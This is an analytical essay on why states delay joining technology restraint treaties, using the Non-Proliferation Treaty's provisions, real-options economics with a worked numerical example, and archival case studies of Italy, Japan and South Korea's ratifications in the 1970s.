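# The value of delaying accession to technology restraint treaties

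## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the choice of when to join

In a restraint treaty, states promise to limit a technology, or not to develop, hold or use it. The best-known example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. It had 191 parties in May 2026, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. That near-universal membership took decades to build. Italy and Japan signed within two years but became parties only in the mid-1970s. China and France stayed outside for more than twenty years, and Brazil for thirty. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined.

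A state may delay joining a treaty because its government expects to learn more about the technology or its rivals, and does not want to give up a choice that is hard to recover before it has done so. A holdout (a state that stays outside a treaty it could join) may instead be bargaining for better terms, or may stay out until other states make that too difficult. Sometimes little can be learned from the date of joining, because the government settled its nuclear policy years earlier for its own reasons and joined the treaty afterwards. Governments that negotiated limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, would also have to choose when to join.

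Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what a state gave up and what it gained when it joined. The treaty's eleven articles contain most of this information, and the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) prints them in full.

### Signature, ratification and accession

A state becomes a party to a treaty by expressing its consent to be bound, and signing often does not express that consent. In *Treaty Signature*, Bradley (2011) explains that states today commonly sign first and consent later through a separate act of ratification, and calls the first step "simple signature". The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Membership* (2015) defines signature as acceptance of the text together with a commitment, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, not to undermine the treaty's purpose while ratification is pending. This duty is loose enough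 that a state that had signed the NPT without ratifying it did not have to admit inspectors.

Ratification has a domestic step, usually a vote in parliament, and an international step, in which the government deposits a document with a depositary, which keeps the treaty's records. The NPT's depositaries are the United Kingdom, the United States and Russia (originally the Soviet Union). For any state that ratifies after March 1970, the treaty takes effect on the day of deposit. A non-nuclear-weapon state must start negotiating its safeguards agreement by that day, and the agreement must enter into force within eighteen months of the start of the talks. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that no one diverts nuclear material to weapons.

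Accession allows a state that never signed a treaty to join it. According to the IAEA's *Glossary of select depositary terms*, it is available only where the treaty provides for it or all the parties agree, and it has the same legal effect as ratification. Under Article IX of the NPT, signature closed when the treaty entered into force, and any state that had not signed may accede "at any time". A latecomer skips the stage between signature and ratification and goes directly from no obligation to full obligation. Only 93 states ever signed, so about half of today's members joined by accession or by succession, in which a new state takes over its predecessor's commitments. Popular accounts blur the distinction between signing and acceding. Kutchesfahani (2018) writes in *The NPT at 50* that France and China signed in 1992, but they acceded, because signature had closed 22 years earlier.

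Some governments openly treated signing as a small commitment that left the decision to join for later. The Washington depositary's status list, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2003), preserves their statements. Switzerland signed in November 1969 and declared that it would not send the treaty to parliament until enough other states had joined. It ratified in 1977, by which time, on Kutchesfahani's count, 99 states had done so. Indonesia announced in March 1970 that its signature was "not to be taken in any way as a decision to ratify", and that it wanted its national security concerns clarified first. It ratified nine years later. West Germany tied its ratification to a safeguards agreement that negotiators had yet to write.

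### What each class of member promised

The treaty divides its members into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. A state that had built a bomb by that date but not detonated one would not have qualified. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, whatever its arsenal.

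Nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear explosives to anyone and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. They may keep their own weapons and do not have to accept safeguards on their facilities. Non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make, receive or seek help in making nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", a phrase that also rules out nuclear explosives for digging canals or mines. Article V instead offered them the benefits of such peaceful explosions at low cost. They must also accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities, known as full-scope safeguards. When the first governments signed, nobody had drafted the agreements that would put these safeguards into practice, so early joiners accepted inspections without knowing how intrusive they would be.

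In return, Article IV affirms the right of all parties to peaceful nuclear energy and commits them to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. How much incentive this gave a state to join depended on what it could get without joining, and the treaty still let non-members buy a good deal. Article III allows members to sell nuclear material and equipment to any non-nuclear-weapon state, party or not, so long as the nuclear material involved is under safeguards. On its face, this condition covers only the material involved in the sale, not the buyer's whole programme. A state that stayed out could keep buying until suppliers chose to ask for more, as many later did by requiring full-scope safeguards before they would export.

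The disarmament promise made in return was weaker still. In Article VI, all parties undertake to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. Kutchesfahani traces the wording to a compromise. India and Sweden had wanted a package that tied non-proliferation to measures such as a freeze on weapon production, Romania wanted specific disarmament steps, and the United States and the Soviet Union would accept neither. Mexico then proposed a duty to negotiate. The article has no timetable or verification provision, and it sets no consequences if the nuclear-weapon states fail to disarm. The non-nuclear states also did not get the security guarantees they had asked for throughout the talks. An Argentine ambassador called the result "the disarmament of the disarmed".

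In 1968, a non-nuclear state considering the treaty faced a definite concession on the day it deposited its instrument of ratification. Much of what it might get in return depended on how other governments would behave over the following years, and a cautious government could observe that just as well without joining.

### How long the promise lasted

Selezneva (2025) recounts in *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension* that the negotiators in Geneva compromised on the treaty's duration. They agreed that 25 years after entry into force, a conference would decide whether the NPT should continue indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. The wording of Article X gave the conference no explicit option to let the treaty lapse. Even so, a joining state could be sure only of a commitment lasting to the end of the first term, and the later it joined, the shorter that commitment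 was. A state that ratified in the spring of 1975 had almost twenty years of the first term left, while one that acceded in the summer of 1992 had less than three.

The conference met in New York from 17 April to 12 May 1995. A majority of the parties could have extended the treaty, but the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* notes that they preferred consensus. On 11 May they made the treaty permanent without a vote, with 174 of the 179 parties taking part, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group. Many non-nuclear states were unhappy about the slow pace of disarmament and feared that an indefinite extension would take away their means of pressing for it.

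Any state that joined after the 1995 decision to extend the treaty indefinitely took on an open-ended commitment from the start. Only parties had a say in that decision, so a state that cared about the outcome had a reason to join by April 1995. Seven states, including Algeria and Argentina, acceded between the beginning of that year and the opening of the conference, though the dates alone cannot show that they joined because of the vote.

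Article X also lets any party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the United Nations Security Council three months' notice, with a statement of those events. North Korea is the only state to have done this. It announced its withdrawal in March 1993, suspended it, and announced it again on 10 January 2003, arguing that it had already served its notice in 1993 and could leave the next day. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies reports that most governments think the withdrawal took effect on 10 April 2003, three months after the second announcement. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

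The withdrawal clause still matters. In November 2026 Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the Iranian parliament's national security and foreign policy committee, said that deputies had drafted and registered bills to leave the NPT and would pass them urgently once the leadership decided on it, as Haqqin.az reported in *Иран готов экстренно выйти из ДНЯО* (2026). Iran has been a party since the treaty entered into force.

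A state can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice, but joining is much harder to reverse in practice than in law, so the date of joining matters. A departing state has to explain itself to the Security Council, which can treat the withdrawal as a threat to peace. North Korea came under heavy sanctions after it left. Withdrawal also restores only a legal freedom. A state that has dismantled its weapons, or never trained people to build them, still lacks those weapons and people when it leaves, and inspectors have spent years mapping its facilities.

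### What the cut-off date did

Article IX recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature. By then, no government could gain that status by rushing a test or by delaying accession until it had tested. A first test in 1974 or 1998, for example, does not qualify.

The cutoff date had the opposite effect for France and China. Both had exploded a nuclear device before it, so they could join in 1970, 1992 or any other year as nuclear-weapon states and keep their weapons. While they stayed outside the treaty, they were also not bound by its ban on helping other states acquire nuclear weapons. However, they had no vote among the parties and lacked whatever standing came with membership.

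Every other state could join only by forgoing nuclear weapons, and what that meant giving up varied between states and over time. A country with no weapons programme gave up an option it might never have used, but if it stayed outside and built an arsenal, it would have to give up the arsenal to join later. India, Pakistan and Israel would have to eliminate their weapons and put all their nuclear material under safeguards to join, according to a tutorial on the treaty by the American non-profit NTI. South Africa did give up its weapons and accede, but it remains the only state to have dismantled a nuclear arsenal it built itself.

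A state that stayed out had almost no hope of getting a later cutoff date for nuclear-weapon status, because Article VIII makes the treaty very hard to amend. An amendment needs a majority of all the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party then on the IAEA's Board of Governors. Any one of the five existing nuclear-weapon members can therefore block the admission of a sixth. The parties have never amended the text. Any concessions that late joiners won by bargaining came outside it, in safeguards agreements, supply contracts, security assurances or money.

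### Who joined late

The dates below follow the entry *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, checked against the Washington status list. The last column counts completed months from 1 July 1968.

| State | Signed | Became a party | Class | Time since opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1 July 1968 | 23 April 1975 (ratification) | Non-nuclear | 6 years 9 months |
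| Italy | 28 January 1969 | 2 May 1975 (ratification) | Non-nuclear | 6 years 10 months |
| Japan | 3 February 1970 | 8 June 1976 (ratification) | Non-nuclear | 7 years 11 months |
| South Africa | – | 10 July 1991 (accession) | Non-nuclear | 23 years |
| China | – | 9 March 1992 (accession) | Nuclear-weapon | 23 years 8 months |
| France | – | 3 August 1992 (accession) | Nuclear-weapon | 24 years 1 month |
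| Ukraine | – | 5 December 1994 (accession) | Non-nuclear | 26 years 5 months |
| Argentina | – | 10 February 1995 (accession) | Non-nuclear | 26 years 7 months |
| Brazil | – | 18 September 1998 (accession) | Non-nuclear | 30 years 2 months |
| India, Pakistan, Israel | – | Never | – | – |

The records differ on three of these dates. For China, the Washington status list gives 17 March 1992, but it covers only deposits made in Washington, and a state may deposit in the three capitals on different days. For France, the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' briefing book gives 2 August, but the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1993), the official registration of the deposit in London, gives 3 August. The briefing book's date for Argentina is a week later than the date in the Dutch and American lists.

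Ukraine's figure of 26 years overstates its own delay, which was about three years because it became independent only in 1991. Before that it was part of the Soviet Union, which had been a party to the treaty from the start.

South Sudan is the only state besides the three nuclear-armed holdouts that NTI lists as never having signed or joined the treaty, and no one believes it has ever sought a bomb. North Korea's status is unsettled. The usual total of 191 parties includes it, but the Center for Nonproliferation Studies left it out and counted 190 in 2015.

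## How waiting to join can be worth something

A government that delays joining a treaty forgoes the benefits members receive, and states that want it to join can put pressure on it. Delay makes sense only if the government gains something that outweighs these disadvantages. Economists studying wilderness, canals and factories worked out what can be gained by waiting, and most of their reasoning also applies to treaties.

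### Where the idea came from

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner who could develop a wilderness now or later. The planner did not yet know how much the wilderness was worth and could not restore it after development. The usual cost-benefit rule is to go ahead if expected benefits exceed expected costs. Arrow and Fisher showed that following this rule leads to too many projects, even for a planner who is not averse to risk, because it ignores the benefit of learning the land's value while there is still a choice about developing it. The economist Claude Henry published the same insight that year.

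Researchers studying business investment later developed a similar idea. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, used it to explain why firms sometimes stop investing all at once. In one example, an economy that imports energy does not know how long a new exporters' cartel will last, so its firms delay buying both energy-saving and energy-intensive machines until they find out.

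McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, then calculated the value of waiting. The right to make an irreversible investment resembles a call option, a contract that lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price, and economists already knew how to value those. Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, popularized this work under the name "real options". A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to undertake an actual project. Investing uses up the option, so Dixit and Pindyck count the option's value as part of the investment's cost.

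Joining a restraint treaty is hard to reverse, and a state that waits keeps its freedom to develop the technology. The same reasoning that led planners to spare a forest can therefore lead a government to keep open the option of building a bomb.

According to *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD handbook on cost-benefit analysis, waiting has this kind of value only if the decision maker is uncertain about the costs or benefits, the choice is costly to reverse, and information that reduces the uncertainty arrives during the delay. Joining a restraint treaty can be costly to reverse even if the treaty, like the NPT, lets members withdraw, because withdrawing does not restore a dismantled programme.

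The third condition is that something is likely to reduce the uncertainty soon. Otherwise, Bernanke points out, uncertainty has no effect on the timing of an investment. A government unsure whether its neighbour is building a bomb may well find out within a few years, but one unsure whether nuclear weapons keep the peace in the long run will probably be just as unsure next year, so that uncertainty gives it no reason to postpone its choice. Learning can explain a thirty-year delay only if relevant news kept coming, or seemed about to come, for most of that time.

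### An example with numbers

Suppose a state must choose between joining a restraint treaty and building the weapon that the treaty bans. The figures are invented and share one arbitrary unit. Membership is worth 10 now and 40 later. A weapons programme has a 0.3 probability of being worth 100, perhaps because a hostile neighbour is arming, and a 0.7 probability of being worth −20, perhaps because the neighbour is not arming and the programme brings only expense and isolation. The government will learn which value is correct before the later period. Until then, if it neither joins nor builds, outside pressure leaves it worse off by 5. Neither joining nor building can be reversed.

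Joining now gives 10 + 40 = 50, while building now gives 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (−20) = 16. If these were the only choices, the government would join.

A government that waits gives up the 10 and bears the 5, but it chooses after the news has arrived. It builds if the programme is worth 100, and joins late for a payoff of 40 if the programme is worth −20. Waiting is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 − 5 = 53, which is 3 more than joining now, so the government waits even though it will probably end up joining.

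The margin is small, so changes in the assumptions can easily reverse the choice. The table shows several such changes, each made separately. Building now is worth 16 in every case.

| Assumption | Join now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 50 | 53 |
| Outside pressure costs 9 instead of 5 | 50 | 49 |
| Late members get half the later benefit | 50 | 39 |
| No news arrives | 50 | 35 |
| A member can leave at a cost of 20 | 62 | 53 |
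| The programme is worth 170 or −50, with the same odds | 50 | 74 |

Waiting becomes the worse choice once pressure lowers the state's payoff by more than 8. Giving late members worse terms has a larger effect here, because it lowers the payoff by 20 in the seven cases out of ten in which the state would eventually join. If no news arrives, the state joins late anyway and has lost 15 by waiting.

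An exit clause raises the value of joining. A member that loses 20 by leaving still gets the first 10, stays if the weapon proves useless, and leaves to build it if the weapon proves valuable. Joining is then worth 10 + 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × (100 − 20) = 62. Joining beats waiting as long as the state would lose less than 50 by leaving. An easier exit therefore brings this state in sooner, but with a three-in-ten chance that it will leave. A fixed term has a similar effect, so the NPT's original 25-year limit probably made early membership a little easier to accept.

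In the last row, the two possible values of the programme are further apart, but their average is still 16. The values of joining now and building now don't change. Waiting gains 21, because the state can take the better upside and still avoid the worse downside by joining.

With the original figures, waiting is the best choice when the probability that the weapon will be valuable is between 0.25 and about 0.92, so a state can have a reason to delay even when it thinks one outcome is much more likely than the other. If the probability is below that range, the state should join at once, and if it is above, the state should build at once.

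### What the gain consists of

Economists have used the term "option value" for more than one quantity. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) distinguishes two that are easy to confuse.

Quasi-option value, a concept that grew out of Arrow and Fisher's article, is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to postpone. In the example, waiting is worth 53 with news and 35 without it, so the quasi-option value is 18. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is how much better off the decision maker is with the ability to wait than with a now-or-never choice, which here is 53 − 50 = 3. It is 15 lower than the quasi-option value because it also counts the losses from delay, which are 10 in membership benefits and 5 from pressure.

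Traeger illustrates the difference with a project that costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal chances. Investing now is worth 1 on average. An investor who waits one period to learn the payoff invests only if it is 4, but must discount the gain because it comes later. If a unit of value next period is worth 0.9 today, waiting is worth 1.35 and the investor should wait. If that unit is worth only 0.6 today, waiting is worth 0.9 and the investor should invest now, even though the quasi-option value is still 0.3.

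Historians of treaties may find in the archives that a government learned a great deal while it stayed outside a treaty, but they can't tell whether the delay was worthwhile without also knowing what the government lost in the meantime. The option value that matters for the timing of accession is the value of what the government learned minus those losses.

Delay can also be worthwhile when a state learns nothing from it. In *Patience Is an Economic Virtue*, a law review article on American offshore oil, Livermore distinguishes waiting for information from waiting for a rising price. If the net revenue from an oil field grows faster than other investments do, its owner gains by leaving the oil in the ground, even with perfect foresight. Treaty membership can likewise become more valuable as more states join. Switzerland signed the NPT in 1969 but put off ratifying until enough others had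 joined. It may have been waiting to learn whether they would. It could also have been confident that they would join and have waited because it saw little benefit in membership before then.

There is little evidence on how large these values are in practice, and most of it concerns the environment. According to the OECD chapter, Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified conserving more of Costa Rica's forests, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to count the forests' benefits to other countries. By contrast, in a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, Corrigan and colleagues found that the cost of committing now instead of waiting a year to learn more was over 75 per cent of what people would pay on average. Neither result transfers directly to weapons, but the Costa Rican one suggests asking first how much a government wanted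 the weapon at all, and only then how much it gained by keeping the choice open.

### Which news matters

Bernanke's paper also gives a rule for when to stop waiting, which is to commit when the loss from delay exceeds the probability that the next period's news will reveal the commitment as a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. In the treaty example, joining turns out to be a mistake with probability 0.3, and the state then loses 60, the difference between a programme worth 100 and membership worth 40. The expected loss from a mistake is therefore 18, which is more than the 15 lost by delaying, so the state waits.

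The rule does not depend on good news. Suppose the worse outcome for the weapons programme were −200 instead of −20. Building now would become much worse, but joining would still be worth 50 and waiting 53, because the state would join in that case anyway. If the better outcome fell from 100 to 90, however, waiting would be worth exactly 50, the same as joining now. Maoz, an economist at the University of Haifa, credits Bernanke with formulating this asymmetry as the "bad news principle".

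For a state considering joining, bad news would be learning that the weapon was worth having. A rival's secret programme, an ally's withdrawal or a technical breakthrough could each make a member regret its promise. A government that expects only more proof that nuclear weapons are expensive and useless gains nothing by waiting, however much of it arrives.

The same rule applies to a state that is inclined to build. In the example, building has a 0.7 probability of proving a mistake, and the mistake again means a loss of 60, so the expected loss is 42. The only loss from waiting is the 5 from pressure. Waiting is therefore far better than building now, but only slightly better than joining now. People who take delay as a sign that a government secretly wants the weapon can easily be wrong, since a government that leans towards joining may wait for the same news.

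Waiting may itself cause irreversible damage. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions is hard to recover, but so is a cooler climate. Uncertainty alone does not determine which risk should weigh more. With a restraint treaty, a rival may finish its own weapon while others deliberate, or the governments willing to negotiate may lose office. A state that considers only the freedom it would lose by joining will overestimate the value of waiting.

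### How much the benefits must exceed the costs

The example has only two dates. In McDonald and Siegel's model the decision maker can act at any moment, and values change all the time. Let *V* be the present value of all the benefits of membership and *F* the value of what the state gives up by joining. The simple rule would be to join as soon as *V* exceeds *F*. The optimal rule is to wait until

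*V*/*F* ≥ *b*/(*b* − 1),

where *b* is a number greater than 1:

*b* = ½ − (*r* − *d*)/*s*² + √{[(*r* − *d*)/*s*² − ½]² + 2*r*/*s*²}.

Here *r* is the interest rate, which measures how heavily the state discounts the future. The payout rate *d* is the benefit the state forgoes per year of delay, as a share of *V*. The volatility *s* is the typical size of the unpredictable yearly change in *V* relative to *F*.

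If the interest and payout rates are both 4 per cent, the terms with *r* − *d* vanish and *b* = ½ + √(¼ + 0.08/*s*²). At a volatility of 20 per cent, *s*² is 0.04, so *b* is 2 and the threshold is 2/(2 − 1) = 2, which means the state should join only when membership is worth at least twice what it gives up. At 40 per cent, *b* falls to about 1.37 and the threshold rises to about 3.7. Doubling the payout rate to 8 per cent lowers the threshold at 20 per cent volatility from 2 to about 1.4.

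McDonald and Siegel found that, for reasonable parameter values, it is optimal to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. The 1982 working paper version of their study describes a project whose benefits equal its cost today, with an interest rate of 2 per cent and a volatility of about 14 per cent. Undertaking it now would gain nothing, but the right to undertake it later is worth 25 cents for every dollar of cost.

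The working paper also allows for a chance that the benefits suddenly disappear. A higher chance works like a higher interest rate and makes waiting less attractive. With the figures above, a 4 per cent yearly chance lowers the threshold from 2 to about 1.6. Governments that want a hesitant state to join can also discourage waiting by making it doubt that the present offer will last.

For treaties, the formula is better at showing which factors raise or lower the value of waiting than at estimating that value. Nobody can measure the volatility of a treaty's benefits. The model also assumes that values change in small random steps, whereas a government deciding about a weapon tends to learn a lot at once, for example from a neighbour's test or a change of regime. It also leaves out other states' reactions, although one state's accession may change the value of membership for others.

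### When delay is not an option

Leaving a choice open does not always create an option in this sense. In *What Is Not a Real Option*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) warned business strategists that a series of investments is not a real option merely because each step follows the last. As a firm explores, it discovers new aims for its project, and the conditions under which it would give up become less clear. Eventually, nobody can tell whether the firm is holding an option or continuing because it has already started.

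The same test is useful for states. A delay counts as an option only if the government intends to decide later. It should have some idea of what it is waiting to learn and when it will reconsider, and it must still be able to choose either to join or to stay out. A delay does not count as an option if the government has set the treaty aside with no plan to return to it, or would stay out whatever it learned.

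For waiting to be worth something, a state must also be able to use the freedom it preserves. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models firms that can adopt AI at once, wait, or pay for a small pilot that teaches them how to use it. The pilot is better than waiting exactly when the capability it builds is worth more than the pilot costs. Hedging, in which a state keeps the ability to build a weapon without building it, resembles the pilot. Without trained people and some facilities, a state outside a treaty may be legally free to build a weapon but unable to do so.

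Adner and Levinthal's warning applies best to hedging. A nuclear research programme creates laboratories, careers and officials with an interest in its survival. After twenty years the government may be keeping the programme for their sake, and may no longer be considering the question that justified delaying accession.

### Other reasons for delay, and how to tell them apart

Late accession alone is weak evidence that a government waited in order to learn, because every government knows more after ten years than it did before. Better evidence would be papers from before the decision that name an open question and state how the answer would change the government's choice. Learning, unlike other explanations of delay, also predicts that the state will join soon after a reassuring answer and stay out or build the technology after an alarming one.

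A government may delay joining a treaty to bargain for better terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that when states care a great deal about the future, agreements become easier to enforce but may become harder to reach, because terms that will last a long time are worth holding out for. A state that delays to bargain joins once enough of its demands are met, without having changed its mind about the weapon, whereas a state that delays to learn would join on the original terms if the news were reassuring. A state can have both reasons to delay. When West Germany made ratification depend on a safeguards agreement that did not yet exist, it could both find out what inspections would involve and try to influence them.

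A state may also be free-riding. If a treaty keeps a country's neighbours from arming, that country is safer whether or not it has joined, and it may prefer to leave the obligations to others. Such a state typically has no serious interest in the technology and is not undecided about it. News about weapons should make little difference to it, but it should respond quickly if members start to reserve trade or technical help for one another. Economists have studied this problem closely for environmental treaties, mostly with game theory, according to *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022), a survey of the evidence on ratification. Ulrich Wagner, for instance, has modelled ratification as a game of timing.

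A more ordinary possibility is that the head of government wants to join but a parliament, a ministry or a coalition partner blocks it. Leaders may also postpone a burdensome ratification until after an election. *How do elections affect international cooperation?* tests this hypothesis on 41 global environmental agreements. In such cases, one would expect the state to sign early, try repeatedly to get the treaty through, and ratify after a vote or a change of majority, with no relevant news from abroad. This pattern is easier to see in states that signed and then ratified than in those that acceded, because an acceding state has no signature date to show when its government first wanted to join.

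Outside pressure belongs less clearly on this list because it usually explains why a delay ended, not why it began. In the numerical example, a rise in pressure from 5 to 9 makes the state join even though it has learned nothing new. A state may therefore have stayed out to learn and then joined before it had its answer, so separate evidence is needed for why it waited and why it joined.

Finally, the government may have made the real decision before it joined. A change of regime, a shift in its alliances or a lack of money leads it to give up its weapons programme, or to conclude that it never wanted one, and it joins the treaty later as a formality or to reassure others. The best test is the order of events. If a state closed its programme several years before it acceded, staying outside during those years did little to keep the choice open. Learning may still explain why it closed the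 programme, but then the relevant date is when it made that decision. A state that has built an arsenal and intends to keep it has also made its choice, so each further year it spends outside the treaty is little evidence of the value of waiting.

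## Italy, Japan and South Korea, 1968 to 1976

When Italy, Japan and South Korea signed the NPT, none of them had nuclear weapons, and all three sought reactors and fuel from abroad. Delaying ratification let them see how inspections would work and whether their neighbours would arm. Yet all three ratified within about two years of India's nuclear test in May 1974. That timing is odd for governments waiting to be reassured, because the test was the treaty's worst setback since it had opened for signature.

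### What the governments were waiting for

Italy's delay is the most clearly documented case of deliberate waiting. On 3 July 1974 the defence staff in Rome sent their minister a note on the subject (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Note from CSMD to MD on Italian ratification of the NPT*, 1974). According to the note, the foreign and defence ministries had agreed when Italy signed the treaty in January 1969 to postpone ratification. They wanted to see the safeguards agreement that the IAEA still had to negotiate with Euratom, the European Community's atomic energy organisation, and to find out what the more important countries of Europe and the Mediterranean would do about the treaty. Waiting could settle both questions, and the answers would affect how much of a burden membership was for Italy.

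Italian leaders also disliked the treaty itself. Nuti (2017), in *Italy as a Hedging State*, a chapter in Bini and Londero's *Nuclear Italy* (2017), traces this to the 1950s, when Rome hoped to gain a share in nuclear weapons through NATO or a European force. It repeatedly ruled out a national bomb as beyond the means of any single European member. Many Italian politicians and diplomats felt betrayed in late 1966, when an American draft of the treaty banned transfers of nuclear weapons to any recipient, including NATO. Meanwhile, Italy expanded its civilian nuclear work. It opened a pilot plant for reprocessing spent fuel in 1970, took a share in a French-led uranium enrichment project, and planned a nuclear-powered supply ship with its navy. Nuti concedes that some of this might have happened without the treaty. Whatever its purpose, the work gave Italy skills relevant to building weapons,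 so its option to do so was not only a legal one.

In January 1972 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato told President Nixon that only a fairly technical question about inspections was holding up Japan's ratification. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney 2020), a study of the three ratifications based largely on declassified American records, finds that Japan's main concern was the supply of civilian nuclear energy. Some politicians in the governing party also wanted to keep the option of building a bomb.

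South Korea's explanations are less convincing. Its officials said that China and North Korea, both outside the treaty, might attack it with nuclear weapons. In 1973 the acting foreign minister told a Canadian ambassador that the National Assembly had been too busy with the budget and domestic debates to ratify. *Bringing Seoul into the Nonproliferation Regime* (Jang 2017), which draws on Korean, Canadian and American archives, points out that President Park Chung Hee firmly controlled the assembly. Park doubted that American forces would stay in Asia, and had been taking steps towards nuclear weapons since about 1970. By late 1973 his government had a $2 billion plan to acquire the means to build them within ten years.

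### How Washington made waiting easier

In February 1969 Nixon decided that the United States would ratify the treaty. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 6*, his national security adviser, Kissinger (1969), passed on his order that there be "no efforts by the U.S. Government to pressure other nations", West Germany in particular, to do the same. In public, officials were to sound optimistic that others would join.

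Nixon went further with Japan. When Sato asked him in January 1972 whether Japan should move to ratify, Nixon answered that it "might take its time, and thus keep any potential enemy concerned", then asked Sato to forget the remark. Kissinger privately confirmed the advice in June 1972 and again in February 1973, when he told Sato to ignore what anyone else might say. The State Department had meanwhile been urging Kissinger to support the treaty publicly in Japan. O'Mahoney shows that word of the advice spread in Tokyo. In September 1974 the Japanese diplomat Masahiro Nishibori told American officials that the few opponents of ratification in the governing party relied largely on the claim that Washington did not want it.

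Nixon saw a benefit in Japan's delay because it kept China uncertain about Japan. That benefit did not depend on Japan learning anything, and it would have lasted as long as Japan stayed out of the treaty. His 1969 order let every American ally wait with little penalty. The United States also kept supplying nuclear material to states outside the treaty.

### India's test pulls both ways

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it called peaceful. The plutonium came from a reactor of Canadian origin.

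Five days later Kissinger, now also secretary of state, issued Nixon's order for a review of American policy on the treaty. At a staff meeting on 8 August, Kissinger questioned whether the treaty was central to stopping the spread of weapons, and whether American action could make any country ratify. Winston Lord, his head of policy planning, replied that the treaty at least already existed and that it prohibited peaceful nuclear explosions. Fred Ikle, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said that Italy and Japan were close to a decision. The officials hoped that making nuclear deliveries or cooperation depend on membership might persuade such countries to ratify.

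India's nuclear test strengthened the case in Italy for delaying ratification. In a note of July 1974, the defence staff warned that countries in the Middle East and Latin America might follow India's example. They listed eight countries in or near the Mediterranean that had not signed the treaty or had strong doubts about ratifying it: Algeria, Saudi Arabia, Israel, Portugal, Spain, Egypt, Libya and Turkey. Even Iran and Yugoslavia, which had already ratified, seemed to be having second thoughts. The staff advised the minister to wait at least until after the treaty's review conference in spring 1975. Roberto Gaja, the foreign ministry's most senior official, published an article on the subject, and a journal printed a call for an Italian bomb. The argument in the press lasted for weeks.

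The reaction in Tokyo was similar. In June, Prime Minister Kakuei Tanaka said publicly that ratification was "under serious reconsideration". The head of Japan's Nuclear Materials Control Center reported that politicians on the right of the governing party now commonly advocated keeping a nuclear option, which no politician would have done openly two months earlier. The United States then weakened its case by announcing plans to sell reactors and fuel to Egypt and Israel, neither of which had ratified the treaty. Japanese opponents of the treaty concluded that Japan could secure its fuel without joining.

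This was bad news in Bernanke's sense, and officials in both capitals at first leaned towards further delay, as the option model predicts.

### Italy ratifies

In May 1974 Roberto Ducci, the foreign ministry's director of political affairs and an opponent of ratification, saw no sign that delay would affect American fuel deliveries. American officials set out to change that impression. The 1973 oil embargo had pushed Italy towards nuclear power, and the state electricity company was asking Washington to help finance four new plants. In January 1975 Ikle warned an Italian diplomat that if Italy did not ratify, Congress might intervene, and both nuclear cooperation and credits could suffer.

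Canada was blunter. When Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau visited Rome in March 1975, the Italians asked Canada to supply natural uranium. The Canadians promised only that they would consider the request seriously once Italy had ratified the treaty and the safeguards agreement.

In 1973, Euratom states concluded a safeguards agreement with the IAEA that applied only while they were parties to the NPT. Italy asked for a waiver of this condition, which would have let it receive the inspections its suppliers required without joining the treaty. Italy was told that the agreement would not enter into force until all the states concerned, including Italy, had joined, so its delay was also holding up its neighbours.

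The Chamber of Deputies debated ratification on 16 April 1975, and the Senate approved it on 23 April. Italy deposited its instrument of ratification on 2 May, together with West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Gaja and Ducci had not changed their minds, but the American ambassador thought the pressure had worked by alerting their political superiors to the consequences of further delay. Prime Minister Aldo Moro told the Italian ambassador in Tokyo that Western suppliers had "unmistakably conditioned their deliveries to our ratification".

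Even then, Italy disputed how much it had given up. A year later, Britain disagreed with Italy's interpretation of how the treaty applied to peaceful nuclear explosions, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *MAE Cable on Italian Ratification of the NPT* (1976).

Italy might have ratified without the threats, though perhaps later. By July 1974 one chamber had approved the safeguards agreement, and the defence staff expected members of parliament to demand quick ratification of the NPT next. A speaker in the parliamentary debate blamed the long delay partly on the need to conclude that agreement first (Camera dei Deputati, 1975). The threats better explain why the government ignored its defence staff's advice to wait until after the review conference, which opened only days after Italy ratified. The government may also have hurried so that it could attend as a full party.

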